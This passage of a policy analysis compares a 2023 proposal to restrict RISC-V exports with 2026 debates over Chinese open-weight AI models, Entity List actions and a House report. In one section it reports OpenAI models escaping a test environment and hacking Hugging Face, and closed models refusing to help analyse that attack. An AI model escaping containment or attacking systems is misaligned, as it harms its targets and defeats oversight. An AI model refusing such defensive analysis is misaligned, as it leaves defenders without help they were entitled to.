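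Suppose a restriction delayed American chips by six months and Chinese chips by a year. Both countries would have worse chips, but the American lead would grow by six months. Mitchell did not necessarily endorse the restriction, and he found the thinking behind it disturbing because it could help bring about the conflict it was meant to prepare for.

His argument shows that the lawmakers could understand open standards and still want a restriction, but not that this restriction would have worked. If the delays in the example were reversed, the American lead would shrink, which is roughly what CSET and ITIF feared. The model also fits RISC-V imperfectly, because companies keep their most advanced work in private designs and share only the standard and some of the software.

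In 2025 Warner counted Chinese firms in nearly half of RISC-V International's board seats, which bears on their influence. CSIS counted 12 Chinese and 9 American firms among the 24 members in the highest membership class, which comes with a board seat, and the shares in that class were the same in October 2026. CSIS also wrote that the United States was slightly ahead on the board, which is hard to reconcile with Warner's count. Warner also argued that American firms had helped bring about Chinese breakthroughs by backing open standards to avoid paying licence fees to other American or allied companies.

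These numbers support closer scrutiny of the board. They are a poor argument for making Americans leave, because if the nine American firms gave up their places, Chinese firms would hold 12 of the remaining 15. Warner himself accepted that RISC-V held "great promise" for American chip designers.

### What has happened since

RISC-V has grown quickly in China without any American restriction. The market research firm Frost & Sullivan estimated that the Chinese market for RISC-V main control chips grew from 1.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 37.7 billion yuan (over $5 billion) in 2025, according to *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. The firm forecast that the market would reach 219.4 billion yuan by 2030.

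China's share of global RISC-V shipments may not have changed much, though. In 2023 the lawmakers warned that this share, reportedly half, would probably grow unless the government intervened. Valerio (2026), in *RISC-V Pivots from Academia to Industrial Heavyweight*, still put it at 50%. Such a round number could be an old estimate that people keep repeating, so it is only weak evidence against the warning.

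Estimates of RISC-V's share of the whole market vary even more. MyDrivers quotes Ni Guangnan, the RISC-V advocate, as saying in 2026 that RISC-V had reached 25% of the global processor market. gmt8press' *RISC-V International CEO Andrea Gallo* (2025) reports that SHD Group, another research firm, estimated only 5.9% for 2024 and did not expect about a quarter until 2031. SHD counted systems-on-chip, which combine a processor with other components, so its estimate and Ni's may not measure the same thing. RISC-V International cites a later SHD forecast of 33.7% by 2031.

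The Chinese government has supported this growth, but the known sums are modest. According to the Washington Times piece, state agencies and sanctioned institutes provided at least $50 million between 2018 and 2023, while startups raised more than $1.1 billion. By comparison, a single European RISC-V project has a budget of €240 million. Beijing was also reportedly planning guidance in 2025 to encourage the use of RISC-V across the country, a form of support that a count of grants would miss.

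American companies have adopted RISC-V on a similar scale. Qualcomm has shipped more than 650 million RISC-V cores, and Nvidia shipped a billion in one year. In July 2026 Qi Xiaoning, an Alibaba vice-president, said that companies from the United States, China, India, Brazil and Europe were still working "as one unified ecosystem" (Shen, 2026, *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*). A restriction would have disrupted more American business in 2026 than in 2023.

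This evidence cannot settle whether the restriction would have worked, because the government never imposed it. Supporters can argue that China's market grew so fast because Washington left RISC-V unrestricted, while opponents can argue that Chinese demand and state backing would have produced the same growth anyway. Deciding between them would require knowing how Chinese firms would have fared without American partners, and no comparable period or country shows this. The United States also changed its controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment over the same years, which affected what Chinese designers could get made.

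Even the years without a restriction are not a clean test of open cooperation, because the threat of one may have pushed Chinese firms towards RISC-V and made some American firms more cautious. The RISC-V foundation had already moved to Switzerland because its members worried about American trade policy, and ITIF observes that China backs RISC-V because it fears being cut off from other technology.

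The lack of a rule does not show that BIS thought a restriction would fail. In July 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked BIS about reports that it had stopped issuing licences on time and had not meaningfully updated the Entity List. If those reports are right, BIS may have left RISC-V alone because it was doing little new on export controls in general.

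## How far the comparison with open-weight AI holds

Export controls can do little about either RISC-V or an open-weight model after publication, but the two differ in most other ways. RISC-V is a document, while a model is a working product that criminals can misuse, and building a leading model takes far more money and computing power. Another difference is that lawmakers in 2023 wanted to keep American expertise from reaching China, whereas by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and American export controls do not stop a Chinese company from publishing one.

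### Who has made the comparison

A web search found only three people who had explicitly compared RISC-V with open-weight AI: Senator Warner, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell and the consultant Ansgar Baums.

In the October 2023 statement that Dawn also carried, Warner treated RISC-V and AI as one problem for export-control law. He did not say whether he meant model weights, training code or something else by AI, and he wrongly described RISC-V as a chip design.

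The same month, Mitchell wrote that the export controls had an "'open'-shaped hole". He thought Congress could not close it completely without badly hurting the software industry, which would fight back, and that lawmakers had therefore singled out RISC-V. He believed they wanted different results for ordinary cloud software, RISC-V and the newest generative AI models, and had no interest in a general policy on openness. If he was right, AI developers could have learned little from a decision on RISC-V about how Washington would treat them.

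Baums, an adviser at the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics, predicted in April 2025 that controls on open-source technology were imminent. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect US Export Control 'Crackdown' on Open Source Tech, Consultant Says*, he thought the easiest method was to put a project's main Chinese contributors on the Entity List. American companies would then stop working on the project, as some had left standards bodies after the Huawei listing. A listing would work mainly by making companies nervous, because the EAR exclude published code and, since 2024, most standards work. The method also suits a project with many contributors better than a model that one company trains and publishes.

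In his 2025 letter, Warner extended his worry about RISC-V to AI software. He named PyTorch, a framework for building and training models, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which is developing a networking standard for supercomputers. Both had admitted leading Chinese firms as members. He did not mention model weights, which resemble RISC-V less than PyTorch does. RISC-V and PyTorch are both shared projects with a foundation, members and ongoing contributions.

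### A futile control or a loophole

People can cite RISC-V for opposite conclusions about AI. The chip analyst Kevin Krewell said in The China Project that Washington could do little to stop Chinese companies building RISC-V processors, and this reasoning counts equally against controls on published weights. The opinion piece in The Washington Times called RISC-V a loophole that the government needed to close, and Warner took much the same view of AI in his 2023 statement.

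Both sides accept that current rules do not reach published technology, but they disagree about whether anything useful is left to control. For RISC-V, what was left was mostly American participation and finished processor designs. For AI, the answer depends on how models differ from instruction sets. No published source seems to analyze those differences, so the comparison has to rest on separate evidence about chips and models.

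### How a model differs from an instruction set

A company that downloads the RISC-V specification still has to design a processor and find a factory to make it, whereas a company that downloads model weights needs only hardware to run them. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Closed models refused to help analyse the attack, so Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

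Publishing weights therefore gives away much more than publishing a standard, which strengthens the case for control before release. It also leaves less to control afterwards. Washington can still restrict chip factories when the instruction set is public. Once a model is public, the only physical input left to restrict is the computing power to run it, which is far less than the power needed to train it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warns that open models reduce the computing power China needs to use AI effectively in its factories, so controls on advanced chips limit that use less.

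RISC-V is also developed through continuing collaboration, which a licence rule could have interrupted. A single developer usually publishes a model's weights in a single release, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall them. Other developers can then adapt the model without contacting the company that made it, and there is no working group for Americans to leave. A rule like Gallagher's would probably achieve even less against published weights than against RISC-V.

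Models age quickly, whereas an instruction set can stay useful for decades because old software still runs on it. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Uren, so even a top model may have open-weight rivals within a year. A government would therefore gain more by stopping the next model release than by stopping the next RISC-V extension. This applies more to competition than to safety, because an old model that can help with a cyberattack keeps that ability.

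The lawmakers who called for restricting RISC-V in 2023 worried about its use by the Chinese state and Chinese companies, not about misuse by criminals or the general public. With AI models, misuse by anyone is a large part of the concern. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. In another case, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy 2026) recounts this case but does not say whether the answer would have worked.

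Export controls are poorly suited to this problem because published weights go to everyone, including Americans. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, written soon after the release of DeepSeek-R1, adds that a new open model may help small groups more than it helps China, which may already have powerful closed models. It proposes instead that each model be assessed before release and that only vetted researchers get the riskiest ones. Instruction sets don't need such assessment, so the RISC-V case is little help in designing this system.

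A leading AI model is also harder for a country to replace than RISC-V. Three people wrote the first RISC-V manual in about a year, while a leading model takes a large team and a huge number of chips. That should make restrictions on models more effective, but only while nobody else is giving away a comparable model, and Chinese companies now are. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* warns that stopping American open-weight releases would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China.

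Users can probably change models more easily than instruction sets. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one that was part of a larger system might take up to six months. But DoorDash had an interest in making its dependence look small.

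Because training is expensive, governments can also act before publication, through either the developer or its computing power. RISC-V had no similar points of control. With its controls on closed weights, the Biden administration tried to act through developers in the United States. For Chinese developers, Washington has to rely mainly on restricting chips. In a separate report on chips, the House Select Committee on China argues that the United States and its allies still control the key chokepoints, because China cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale and quality it wants. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that chip controls did not stop DeepSeek from developing highly competitive open-weight models. These controls can delay or weaken Chinese models, but they give Washington no say over whether a finished model is published.

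### American controls and Chinese models

The 2023 proposal depended on Americans having something to withhold. With open-weight models, they have much less to withhold than they once did. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2026. In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its flagship model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

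An American company that downloads Qwen exports nothing, so the nearest precedent in the 2023 letter is its last question rather than its licence proposal. That question was about what Chinese dominance in RISC-V hardware would mean for connected devices and critical infrastructure. The direct way to address this kind of risk is to restrict imports or use. Senator Josh Hawley proposed an import ban on Chinese AI models, including open ones, soon after DeepSeek-R1 came out.

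Much of the 2026 dispute has nonetheless been about the Entity List. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Pressure grew in July, when Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Entity List designations would be "on the table".

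OpenAI had told the House China committee earlier in the year that DeepSeek was also distilling ChatGPT, and Google and Anthropic published similar findings, according to The Edge Singapore. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six leading Chinese developers of distillation. But it is unclear how much distillation matters. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance. His view carries some weight because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

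Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to get American chips and other controlled items, which might delay its next model. It would not stop Moonshot from publishing weights or Americans from downloading them. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, was already on the list when it released the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks that NIST, the US standards agency, had identified. An American developer reported in September 2026 that this model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release that spring.

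American companies that use Chinese models campaigned against restrictions. In July, a coalition of more than 20 large technology companies and an association of 200 small ones urged the administration not to restrict the models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, argued that research on open models would continue without Americans, who would also find it harder to inspect systems that everyone else was using.

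This resembles the think tanks' argument against making Americans leave RISC-V, except that Americans cut off from Kimi K3 would lose a cheap model they can run on their own machines, rather than influence over a shared standard. They have no formal say in Kimi K3's development. Both sides also have money at stake. Small companies want inexpensive models, and Nvidia, which joined the campaign, sells chips to people who run them. OpenAI and Anthropic lose business to free alternatives. An Axios source quoted by Uren said that leading laboratories or their allies lobbied for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

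MacCarthy thinks the campaign went too far, because the administration apparently left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety reviews altogether. He opposes a general ban but would outlaw dangerous models that failed an assessment. He argues that banning published weights is possible because most people get them from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach these companies. Enforcement against them would probably keep most businesses from using a banned model, but it would do less to stop an attacker who had saved a copy or rented servers abroad. MacCarthy accepts that dealing with foreign facilities would require cooperation, particularly with China.

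Beijing may itself restrict the models. Reuters reported on 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington think tank. FDD links this to growing concern in China about what the models can do in cyberattacks. Uren also doubts that the Chinese government will long tolerate powerful models with easily removed safeguards. Until now, publishing the models has served both Chinese companies, which use it to win acceptance overseas, and the state, which wants an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. In November the House chairmen still said only that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting overseas access.

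If Beijing did act, it could restrict Chinese developers before they published their models, which Washington cannot do. Export controls work only at the right chokepoints, as Khawam argued in September. One of the most important chokepoints for the leading open-weight models is now in China. RISC-V has no such chokepoint in either country, because its standards body is Swiss and its specification is already complete enough to use.

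### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November the House Select Committee on China, which had written the RISC-V letter, and the House Homeland Security Committee published their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on Chinese open-weight models. They had started the investigation in April with inquiries to American companies. In the foreword the two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, compare the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen acknowledge that models are harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can download one, adapt it and rename it.

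The report has 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- start an American open-weight AI initiative;
- create a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the AI components in a product;
- bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
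- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

Bot Mutiny adds that the federal bar would also cover the government's own systems and allow narrow waivers. Other recommendations cover sharing threat information, penalizing "illicit extraction" (distillation) and working with allies. Penalties for distillation could well involve sanctions or the Entity List, but they would target how a developer got its capabilities rather than publication.

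The measures Smalley lists would limit where Americans use Chinese models and help American companies compete with them. None resembles Gallagher's licence requirement. The 2023 signatories also asked for an open-source community with allies, but only as a secondary request. In 2026 the chairmen led with the American alternative, asking President Trump to give its developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would similarly promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

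The administration also seems reluctant to ban the models. Two days before the House report, Reuters wrote that the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, to discourage that use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. On 24 November the Commerce Department added to the Entity List an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies linked to the firm Megaspeed. But ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives the reason as suspected diversion of AI chips to China, not the publication of models. Non-exhaustive searches up to early December found no listing of Moonshot.
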